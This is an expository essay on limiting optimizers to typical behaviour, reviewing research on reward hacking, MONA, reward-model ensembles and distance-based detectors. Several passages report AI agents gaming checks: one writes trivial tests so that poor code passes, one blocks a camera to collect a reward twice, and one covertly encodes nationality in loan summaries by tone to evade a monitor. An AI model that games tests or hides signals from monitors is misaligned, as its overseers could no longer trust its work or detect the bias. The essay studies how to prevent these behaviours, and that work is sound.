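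The pepper example also works only if the steps push in the same direction. Random departures partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of deals, while the total effect of a steady lean towards buying grows in proportion to that number. An agent that buys 60% of the time is 2 standard deviations above an ordinary result after 100 deals and 20 after 10,000.

In many settings, something limits how far such a plan can go. Pepper, for example, gets more expensive as the agent buys it, and the rising price may make further purchases unprofitable long before the agent has 186 extra sacks. Cornering the market also matters only because the town's supply is small, and the same purchases would make no difference in a market of a million sacks.

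Engineers choose parts whose effects on one another they understand, and they calculate the total load on a bridge before it is built. A typical beam is safe in a bridge partly because an engineer has checked that total. A typicality model that measures only how typical each beam is omits this check, though for most bridges the omission would do no harm.

### Actions and the states they lead to

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes two things that a typicality limit might compare. A policy's action distribution gives the probability of each action in a given state. Its occupancy measure gives the share of time the policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, usually with less weight on later steps. The difference between two policies can be much larger by one of these measures than by the other.

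In one example, a policy monitors the glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and gives insulin. The true value is the patient's health, but the score puts weight on saving money on insulin. A policy trained on this score tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Comparing their doses would show only a small change, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

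Atypical steps can also produce typical outcomes. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but its score also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The policy that goes to the sprinkler takes actions closer to those of a safe but mediocre policy than a good watering policy does. However, the good policy is closer to the safe one in the states it visits, because both spend most of their time watering. A strict limit on how far actions can differ from the safe policy's could therefore rule out the improvement designers want and allow the sprinkler exploit.

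Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a very broad class of penalties on action distributions, not only KL divergence, some environment exists in which a policy improves the penalized score while lowering true value. In that environment, the correlation between the score and true value under the base policy can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof uses a state that the system can leave but never return to. Suppose a system starts in a good state, the base policy has a 1% chance per step of permanently entering a bad one, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The system then spends about half its weighted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance to 2% adds only about 0.004 nats of KL divergence from the base policy per step, but raises the bad state's share to about two-thirds. If the chances and the discount are all ten times smaller, the divergence falls to about 0.0004 nats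 per step and the shares hardly change. If the score wrongly favours the bad state, a small enough divergence per step will not keep the optimizer from raising the chance of entering it.

The distinction disappears when there is only one step. A chatbot trained on single replies receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two kinds of divergence are equal in that case. They expected the difference to matter once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, observes that rewarding such agents only for the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

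### Rating whole plans

One fix is to have the typicality model rate the whole season's trading. But there are 2^1000 possible sequences of purchases and sales, or about 10^301, and no archive could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every new season, even a harmless one, would be a sequence nobody has seen before.

Better probability estimates would not solve this. If the merchant buys and sells at random with equal chances, every sequence of 1,000 deals has the same probability. Even with a perfect model of her trading, a density threshold or a typical-set test would not distinguish 1,000 purchases in a row from any other season.

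The model has to compare summaries of plans instead. The change in the merchant's stock is a good one. In 1,000 past seasons, the largest gain would probably be about 100 sacks, so a gain of 186 would stand out. But this summary works because we already know that stock matters. An agent could buy contracts for later delivery, or leave the pepper in a partner's warehouse, and the merchant's own stock would look normal. Adding more summaries brings back the shortage of data, because 20 quantities at ten levels each have 10^20 combinations.

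Rating whole plans therefore helps most where designers know which totals to watch. It can work very well for those totals, even with limited records.

### Rating the states reached

Laidlaw and colleagues propose another repair, which is to compare the states the agent reaches with those the base policy reaches. A town where one trader holds most of the pepper is an unusual state, whichever deals led to it. In most of their simulated tasks, limiting divergence in states preserved true value better than limiting divergence in actions.

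Divergence between occupancy measures is harder to measure, however, because developers usually have to estimate it, whereas they can compute the divergence between two action distributions directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the agent's states from the base policy's, and use its output to set the penalty. They keep retraining it as the agent changes, which makes a fixed mistake harder to exploit. But the discriminator is a learned model that can still make mistakes, and training against it rewards the agent for reaching atypical states that it misclassifies as typical, such as an empty warehouse alongside a partner's full one.

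Developers can let an agent act in a simulator and see where it ends up, but a limit that has to stop a plan in advance in the real world must rely on a prediction of the plan's outcome. Errors in these predictions can compound. If a forecast of a growing quantity is 1% too low at every step, it is too low by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Slow processes that settle back to normal are much easier to forecast.

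Averaging over time can also hide brief disasters. If the agent reaches a bad state only at the last of 1,000 equally weighted steps, that state accounts for just 0.1% of the occupancy measure. A car that goes over a cliff earlier changes the measure much more, because it stays there. Designers can catch a bad ending by rating the final state separately, provided they know when the plan's effects end.

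### Rewarding one step at a time

The remaining repair is to change the optimizer. The agent buys too much pepper because reinforcement learning credits earlier purchases with the end-of-season profit they made possible. If each purchase were credited only with its own reward, training would not favour a purchase for helping to corner the market.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent earns a high total reward by an undesired strategy, and at least two of its steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize

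reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect an action to be, without observing what it leads to. The agent can still follow long plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. It gains nothing from preparing an exploit unless the preparation itself earns approval.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same reward at each step. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A separate model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and then poor code. With MONA, it earned less measured reward,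 but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor caught almost nothing. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this agent's performance but not that of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

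The problem of typical steps is similar to a case where a cautious summary of somebody's finances leads to a rejection. Each step is ordinary, and the exploit is in how the two connect.

The third setting was a toy grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over a long horizon learned to do this, while the one-step MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit.

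These results are evidence that the length of the horizon matters, since the rewards were the same. They provide little evidence about plans with a thousand steps, because the two language-model settings had only two steps each and the third, longer setting was a toy. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a series of auctions, which was closer to cornering a market, in which two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices. Agents with ordinary training explored such arrangements but did not settle on them, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

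### What the overseer has to notice

The benefit depends on approval that isn't based on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its success served as the approval. The agent again learned to covertly encode nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. Using a prediction market for approval could fail the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward.

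MONA also removes an incentive to accumulate pepper without preventing the accumulation. Suppose an overseer rates every purchase at 0.51 and every sale at 0.50, without checking how much pepper the agent holds. An agent that maximizes each rating buys every time and corners the market, even though it has no incentive to corner it. An overseer who checked the agent's holdings before each rating could stop this, but would then be watching the total as well as the steps.

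Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out multi-step exploits, but they think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to stumble on one that looks good and does harm. Their view is plausible for an elaborate scheme, such as a code hidden in a loan summary, but less plausible for a steady drift in one direction, which requires no coordination.

Overseers will often be learned models, but there is little evidence on how these perform. In March 2026, Heath published a follow-up on the camera game. Heath analysed the original data without repeating the full training, and found exploits in 91.5% of games under ordinary training and none under MONA with exact approval. Heath then replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and exploitative behaviour. The best version also produced no exploits, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games, against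 99.9% with exact approval. It was trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result leaves open whether learned approval would remain safe with enough training to make the agent useful.

### What a short horizon costs

MONA does not stop an exploit that fits inside one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Designers therefore want steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, but if the steps are too small, the overseer may not see their combined effect.

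The loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after it, the trained agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. The agent can do better than an imitator, which repeats the expert's mistakes, because at each step it picks the best action according to the expert's estimates. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would do as well as any agent could.

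Real overseers sometimes fail to recognize a good strategy. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that move would have been difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn, because people would not have approved it in advance. They accept this loss for future systems whose rewards may be wrong, since an overseer who cannot follow a strategy may also be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or an exploit. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could usually still detect and correct.

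## Whether outcomes better than any on record must be atypical

The possible loss of moves like AlphaGo's 37th illustrates a general problem with typicality limits. People want highly capable systems partly for results that nobody has achieved, such as a cure for a disease that no existing treatment can cure. A limit strict enough to keep a system close to past behaviour might rule those results out, and loosening it enough to allow them might also allow dangerous ones. If designers always faced this dilemma, typicality limits would be useful only for tasks that people can already do well.

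Whether they always face it depends on what "atypical" means. An option can be atypical in three ways:

- Rare: the base policy would seldom choose it, although it is the same sort of thing as the usual choices.
- New in kind: it contains something that no past example contains.
- Record-breaking: it is better than every past example on a familiar scale of quality.

The purpose of a typicality limit is to exclude options that are rare enough or new enough in kind, but it doesn't have to exclude an option just because its outcome is better than any on record.

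### A perfect exam paper

Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam with 100 questions, and each student has a 90% chance of getting any given question right. The best paper will probably have 98 right answers. Each student has only about a 1 in 37,600 chance of a perfect paper, so a perfect paper would very likely beat everything on record, even though each of its answers is the one most students give.

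A limit on each answer separately would accept the perfect paper. So would a high-probability limit on whole papers, because the perfect paper is the most probable single paper, just as all heads was the most probable sequence for the biased coin. But a typical-set test that accepts papers with 84 to 96 right answers would pass about 97% of the students and reject the perfect paper.

A test like that rejects records achieved honestly as well as those achieved by cheating. Designers may still have good reason to use it, since a record score can be a sign of cheating. For example, the pepper merchant's most profitable season might be the one in which her agent corners the market.

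### The move that people would not have played

AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000. The move was rare but not new in kind, since it put a stone on an empty point like any other move in Go.

A limit on improbable moves could have excluded this one while hardly affecting ordinary play. About 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, so the moves to which the model gave a probability of one in 10,000 or less had a combined probability of at most 3.25%. If the model is accurate, a limit that rejects all such moves would overrule human players at most 3.25% of the time in positions like this. Designers who tested the limit on human games would see little wrong with it.

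Loosening the limit admits bad moves along with good ones, because most rare moves are bad. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which uses self-play to push a chess network beyond the search it learned to imitate, warns that undirected exploration mostly tries obviously bad moves. An agent needs a KL budget of about 9.2 nats to play a one-in-10,000 move with certainty, and with 10 nats Cohen and colleagues' teacher could already stay silent much of the time.

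AlphaGo could distinguish good rare moves from bad ones by searching ahead and scoring each move by its estimated chance of winning. This was safe because its designers only wanted moves that helped it win, so the score left out nothing important. When a score is imperfect, the same kind of search that finds very good rare options also finds harmful ones.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that using a KL penalty to avoid radically inhuman behaviour "could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence". But they describe their own cautious proposal as a route to "decently-superhuman performance", so they do not think that staying close to human behaviour must limit a system to human-level performance.

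### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

An early experiment with chess shows that an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The models had to predict the next move from the previous moves alone, without the board position or any information about ratings.

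An exact imitator cannot beat the best of its teachers in this setting, at least when all the teachers are equally likely to have supplied any given move, because its expected result is then the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues got round this by lowering the model's temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

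Suppose that in some position each player plays the good move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. An exact imitator also plays the good move 60% of the time, but a model that always chooses the most common move plays the good one every time, because the mistakes are spread out.

Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the chance of winning.

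A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Voting does not remove a mistake that many players share.

A rule restricting each move to typical ones would have allowed nearly every move the successful models made, since they played the moves they predicted their teachers were most likely to play. This is good evidence that record-breaking play need not be atypical move by move. But the record was artificial, since many people play above a 1500 rating. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

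Later work found two more ways for a model to outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented facts written by simulated experts. In the version closest to the chess experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any given question, and because the wrong answers were scattered, the right answer was usually the most common one.

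In another version, the experts had different specialities, and each knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. This is how one chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law.

In the hardest version, each question joined two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could answer it. For example, one expert might know who a person's employer is, and another might know where that employer has its office. The model got 34% of these questions right when it had to answer at once, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. Writing that fact down turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, and a limit on single steps would allow both.

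Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Their models surpassed each expert by using the experts' combined knowledge.

### Whether training takes language models beyond their base

Reinforcement learning might supply what imitation leaves out. Developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, and reward correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems that the base model could already solve, though rarely.

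In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training by counting the problems each model solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

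Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to easy arithmetic problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of the 25 such problems the base model had solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model bounds what the trained model can do.

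Nvidia researchers who developed ProRL, a method that trains a small model for much longer, argued instead that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning mainly in fields where the base models were already well trained. Elsewhere, they argued, reinforcement learning can take a model much further. ProRL penalizes KL divergence from a reference model but periodically replaces that reference with a more recent copy of the model in training. The penalty therefore restrains each stage of training without fixing how far the model can move in total, so any gain beyond the base model comes partly from replacing the reference.

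*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, assesses ProRL less favourably. The study gave ProRL's second version and its base model the same 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On one hard type of graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a few other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead however many attempts the base model had.

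How much the base model can do depends on how long one is prepared to wait. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a strict sense no answer is ever beyond it. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If the base model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 1/10,000, the probability that AlphaGo's model gave move 37, its chance of solving the problem at least once is 2.5% in 256 attempts and 56% in 8,192. The problem would therefore usually count as beyond the base model in a study with 256 attempts, but more often than not as within reach in one with 8,192.

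*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view to Yue and colleagues. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what the training changes. They had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on a single attempt.

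| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model | Solved by the base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model had disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture did better than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

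In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, usually before checking its work. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut its success rate from 10% to about 4.5%. Most of the benefit came from choosing well among familiar words, and a limit on single tokens would do little to prevent that.

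For the same reason, such a limit would do little to prevent harm. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of the solutions because each one changed what the base model wrote next. If a few ordinary words can redirect a solution towards the right answer, they can presumably redirect other text towards a bad result, as the doubtful tone of the loan summaries did.

These experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers, so they are weak evidence about what the largest models can discover on unsolved problems.

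### New theorems from ordinary inferences

Mathematics is a good test because a theorem can be new even if every step in its proof is familiar. Many proofs consist largely of standard moves, such as substituting one expression for another or splitting a problem into cases. If a mathematician has ten reasonable moves at each step, there are 10^40 possible chains of 40 steps, and people have tried hardly any of them. One of the untried chains might prove a conjecture that has been open for a century. A rule that only required each step to be typical would allow the whole proof.

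Like a proof, cornering the pepper market takes only ordinary steps, but those steps cause harm together even though each is harmless alone. Proofs don't have this problem because if every inference is valid, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions, however unusual the combination of inferences.

However, an inference can look ordinary and still be invalid. If each step of a 200-step proof has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the proof has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A typicality model may well accept a faulty proof written in the usual style, whereas a program that checks each inference would reject it.

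A proof can pass that check without being typical, because the program checks only that the result follows from its assumptions. If an AI system proved hundreds of new theorems and all the proofs passed, somebody would still have to compare their steps with those of earlier proofs to find out whether ordinary inferences had been enough.

Some mathematical advances did need a step that was new in kind. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, which has the solution x = 4, the formula gives

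x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Cardano's formula solves x³ = 15x + 4 by adding the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. This looked meaningless because no ordinary number has a square of −121. Rafael Bombelli calculated with such roots anyway and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. A limit that allowed only the kinds of step found in earlier accepted proofs would have stopped him at √−121, even though both the equation and its solution were ordinary.

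### Where designers have to choose

The dilemma is weakest where people already know what to do but do it unreliably. A system that reads medical scans could make fewer mistakes than any doctor by giving, for each scan, the answer that most good doctors would give. It could also combine the knowledge of specialists who never meet. Its designers may have to avoid flagging unusually good results as suspicious, but they can still strictly limit how atypical each judgement can be.

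When the best options are merely rare, designers have to loosen the restriction to typical outcomes, and the danger depends on how well they can tell good rare options from bad ones. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a company that wants an unusually profitable strategy has no comparable test of whether a strategy is good, because profit omits much of what its owners and the public care about.

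The dilemma is strongest for new kinds of options whose effects nobody can check in advance. In 1967, surgeons in Cape Town replaced a man's heart with one from a human donor. A strict rule allowing only operations like those that had already succeeded in people would have excluded this transplant. A looser rule allowing operations nobody had performed would have permitted it, along with many others that would have killed the patient for no benefit.

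The operation was familiar if described broadly as "replacing a failing organ with a donor's", since surgeons had been transplanting kidneys successfully since 1954. But that description also covers attempts to transplant organs that surgeons had no idea how to connect. Describing the options more broadly therefore loosens the limit, and designers still need some way to tell which of the newly admitted options are safe.

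A better reply is that the record can grow. People can try something slightly outside it under close supervision and add it to the approved examples if the result is good. The limit then delays new kinds of options instead of forbidding them permanently. This approach suits medicine better than tasks where the first attempt can do irreversible harm. It is also slow. The man who received a heart transplant in Cape Town lived for 18 days afterwards, and years passed before the operation became a dependable treatment.

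## Better measures of typicality

A better typicality model could make it easier to choose between a strict limit and a loose one. If the model admitted good rare options without admitting bad ones, designers could loosen the limit at little risk. Improving the model is also the most direct reply to the claim that the restriction relocates edge instantiation, because an optimizer can choose a wrongly accepted option only if one exists and the optimizer finds it.

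This reply allows the typicality model to be imperfect, as long as its errors are too rare for the optimizer to find or too mild to do much harm. The harm depends on the largest error that a search of realistic size can exploit, which may be much smaller than the model's worst error.

Much of the evidence comes from language models trained with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Training a language model to raise this score can lead to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Reward models tend to be less accurate on answers unlike those they learned from, so researchers have looked for ways to detect such answers and keep the language model from producing them.

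### Reward models that must agree

One method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give an answer a high score only if they agree. An answer that exploits an error in one model may get a low score from the others.

The benefit of requiring several models to approve an answer depends on how many errors they share. Suppose each of five models approves one bad answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all five approve only one bad answer in 10^15. But if all five share a tenth of their errors, they all approve about one bad answer in 10,000. The four extra models then cut the error rate by a factor of ten, and adding 50 more with the same shared errors would hardly cut it further.

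Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. On data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest model size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 outputs, the picks differed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors and gave overly high scores to each other's top-ranked outputs.

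Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five models at a time, for instance by averaging their scores and subtracting the standard deviation. These ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models, especially when the five came from separate pretraining runs, but they did not end it. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, systems trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The members of each ensemble made similar errors about these features, so there was little disagreement to detect.

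The study did optimize against the ensemble, both through reinforcement learning and by picking the best of up to 64 samples. Picking the best of n samples moves a system at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from its starting point. For 64 samples, that is about 3.2 nats, much less than the 10 nats that let Cohen and colleagues' teacher stay silent much of the time. Two automatic judges provided the estimates of true value. One was a larger reward model, which might share the smaller models' errors because it was trained on the same data. The other was Google's PaLM 2 language model, which was not trained on that data.

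Much of the later work tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several scoring outputs to one shared network, train small add-ons to it, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. In one comparison, the add-ons were more effective against reward hacking than the extra outputs. But sharing a network may give up some of the independence that made separately pretrained models work better.

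### Distance inside a reward model

Another kind of detector compares a network's internal response to an answer with its usual responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model that summarizes each answer in 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favours summaries that predict which answer people prefer and contain little else.

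They recorded these summaries for answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and used them as the standard of typicality. For a new answer with summary s, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where μ is the average of the recorded summaries and Σ describes how much their numbers vary, separately and together. With a single number, D is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. If one number has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 5 adds little distance in the first and a lot in the second.

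Across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay much further away than other answers. Miao and colleagues then subtracted γ × D from the score, where γ sets how heavily distance is penalized, so that reinforcement learning optimized directly against the detector. They trained for one pass through the prompts.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4 on prompts meant to test harmlessness, Llama 2 trained with this distance penalty won 39% of the time against Llama 2 trained without it and lost 16%, with the rest ties. Against Llama 2 trained with a standard KL penalty, it won 30% and lost 24% on the same prompts. On ordinary requests for help, it won 57% and lost 13% against the KL version, perhaps because the distance penalty left the model freer to change its wording.

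How well the method works depends heavily on the reward model, the distance measure and the value of γ. Outliers matched reward hacking in this specially trained reward model but were an unreliable sign of it in an ordinary one. Two simpler distance measures failed to separate the hacked answers from the rest. In tests with Llama 2, reward hacking returned when γ was below 0.1.

GPT-4 is also an imperfect stand-in for true value. To identify reward hacking, it checked answers for repetition, excessive caution and going off topic. A fluent answer built on a false claim would not fit any of these descriptions. Comparing pairs of answers with GPT-4 could catch more kinds of fault, but only those GPT-4 can detect.

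The distance also has the same weakness as the hundred-dimensional ball in the fertilizer example. Suppose the 128 numbers are independent and follow bell curves. An ordinary answer then has a distance of about √128 ≈ 11.3. An answer that is ordinary in 127 respects but six standard deviations out in the last has a distance of about √163 ≈ 12.8. With γ = 0.1, the extra distance lowers its score by only about 0.15. The answer would also pass Miao and colleagues' 1% significance test for outliers, which flags distances above about 13. Since GPT-4's ratings held up during training, the optimizer probably did not find a damaging direction of this kind, but it had only one pass.

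Miao and colleagues also trained a language model against an ordinary reward model and used the detector only to decide when to stop. They stopped when the share of outliers rose. This worked better than a KL penalty, and it gives the language model no reward for evading the detector.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

A more direct approach is to keep the language model to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO). Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. If this output gives a token a probability of one in 10,000 or less, BSPO treats the token as unsupported and assigns the lowest possible value to continuing with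 it. Supported tokens keep their normal value. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the starting model, including moves towards answers that the reward model can judge well.

Probabilities were informative here, though they can be a poor guide to what is familiar, as Glow's were for house numbers. Dai and colleagues compared answers from three runs of ordinary reinforcement learning with the starting model's answers. The reward model picked the better answer 72% to 76% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but only 58% to 62% of the time when they contained unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

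Dai and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure true value throughout training. They used it to label 30,000 pairs of answers and trained three smaller reward models of different sizes on those labels. Reinforcement learning then optimized a smaller model's score, with the larger model's score as an independent check. With BSPO, both scores rose throughout training for all three sizes. Most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, still raised the smaller model's score while lowering true value. With one type of ensemble, answers grew almost to the maximum length, which suggests that its members all gave higher scores to long answers.

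Another test used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the trained system's answers to the starting model's.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a limit | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This is good evidence that a better detector helps, because the optimizer trained against the detector and its answers were still improving at the end, according to a judge that had no part in the training. In another comparison, a method that learns directly from preferences, without searching against a reward model, won 62% of the time against unlimited reinforcement learning but only 26% of the time against BSPO. A well-limited search apparently did better than either no search or an unlimited one.

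Dai and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized form, BSPO keeps improving until it reaches the highest-scoring policy that uses only supported tokens. Such an optimizer fully searches its accepted region, as the relocation claim assumes. The proof guarantees only the score, so true value is safe only if the reward model is accurate enough inside that region, where it still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model and that errors from its training are a separate problem.

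Judging one token at a time also allows strange combinations. Ten tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, have a combined probability of about 10^−37, yet BSPO would accept them all. The result may be a sensible new sentence or an unusual way to raise the score, and the token limit treats both the same.

BSPO did not need a precisely tuned threshold. It worked well at one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. Progress was slower at one in 1,000, perhaps because that threshold rejected familiar tokens, and at one in 10 million, perhaps because it accepted unfamiliar ones.

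### Applicability domains in molecular design

Chemists have a similar idea called the applicability domain, which is the range of molecules for which they trust a program to predict some property. One common rule requires a new molecule to resemble at least one molecule in the program's training data. Chemists can measure the resemblance by listing each molecule's structural features and dividing the number that both molecules have by the number that at least one of them has. If one has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 36, their similarity is 36/54, or about 0.67, so the new molecule would pass a threshold of 0.6.

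A design program that searches for high predicted potency can exploit a predictor's errors, much as a language model exploits a reward model's. Restricting the search to the predictor's applicability domain excludes the molecules least like its training data. But a drug has to meet several goals at once, such as potency, solubility in water and safety, and the predictors for these properties may have been trained on quite different molecules. If each of the three domains independently covered 10% of the candidates, only 0.1% would lie in all three.

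Strict thresholds may therefore leave no molecule worth making. The designers can loosen some thresholds, but they must then decide which predictions most need to be accurate. They might accept a rough estimate of a molecule's solubility but require a reliable estimate of its toxicity.

A fixed similarity formula has no learned errors for a search to exploit, but it can still miss differences that matter. For example, replacing one hydrogen atom in acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, with fluorine produces fluoroacetic acid, a deadly poison. If a toxicity predictor misses such a difference, a search for potent molecules that are predicted to be safe may select the ones whose danger the predictor underestimates most.

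The predictor's own score cannot show whether an applicability domain prevented this, but chemists can find out by making and testing some of the top-ranked molecules. Laboratory tests measure true value better than another learned model does, though they are slow and may cover only a few properties. The tests should include molecules from searches of different sizes, because a domain that works when a program ranks 1,000 candidates may fail when it ranks a billion.

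### Retraining the detector

The detectors for language models described above stay fixed while the optimizer changes, so once the optimizer finds a false accept, it can keep using that error. If designers keep retraining the detector, the error may last only until the next update.

Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell an agent's states from the base policy's. It needs no labels for which states are bad. If the agent settles on one strange exploit, that exploit becomes a consistent difference between the agent and the base policy, which makes it easier for the discriminator to learn.

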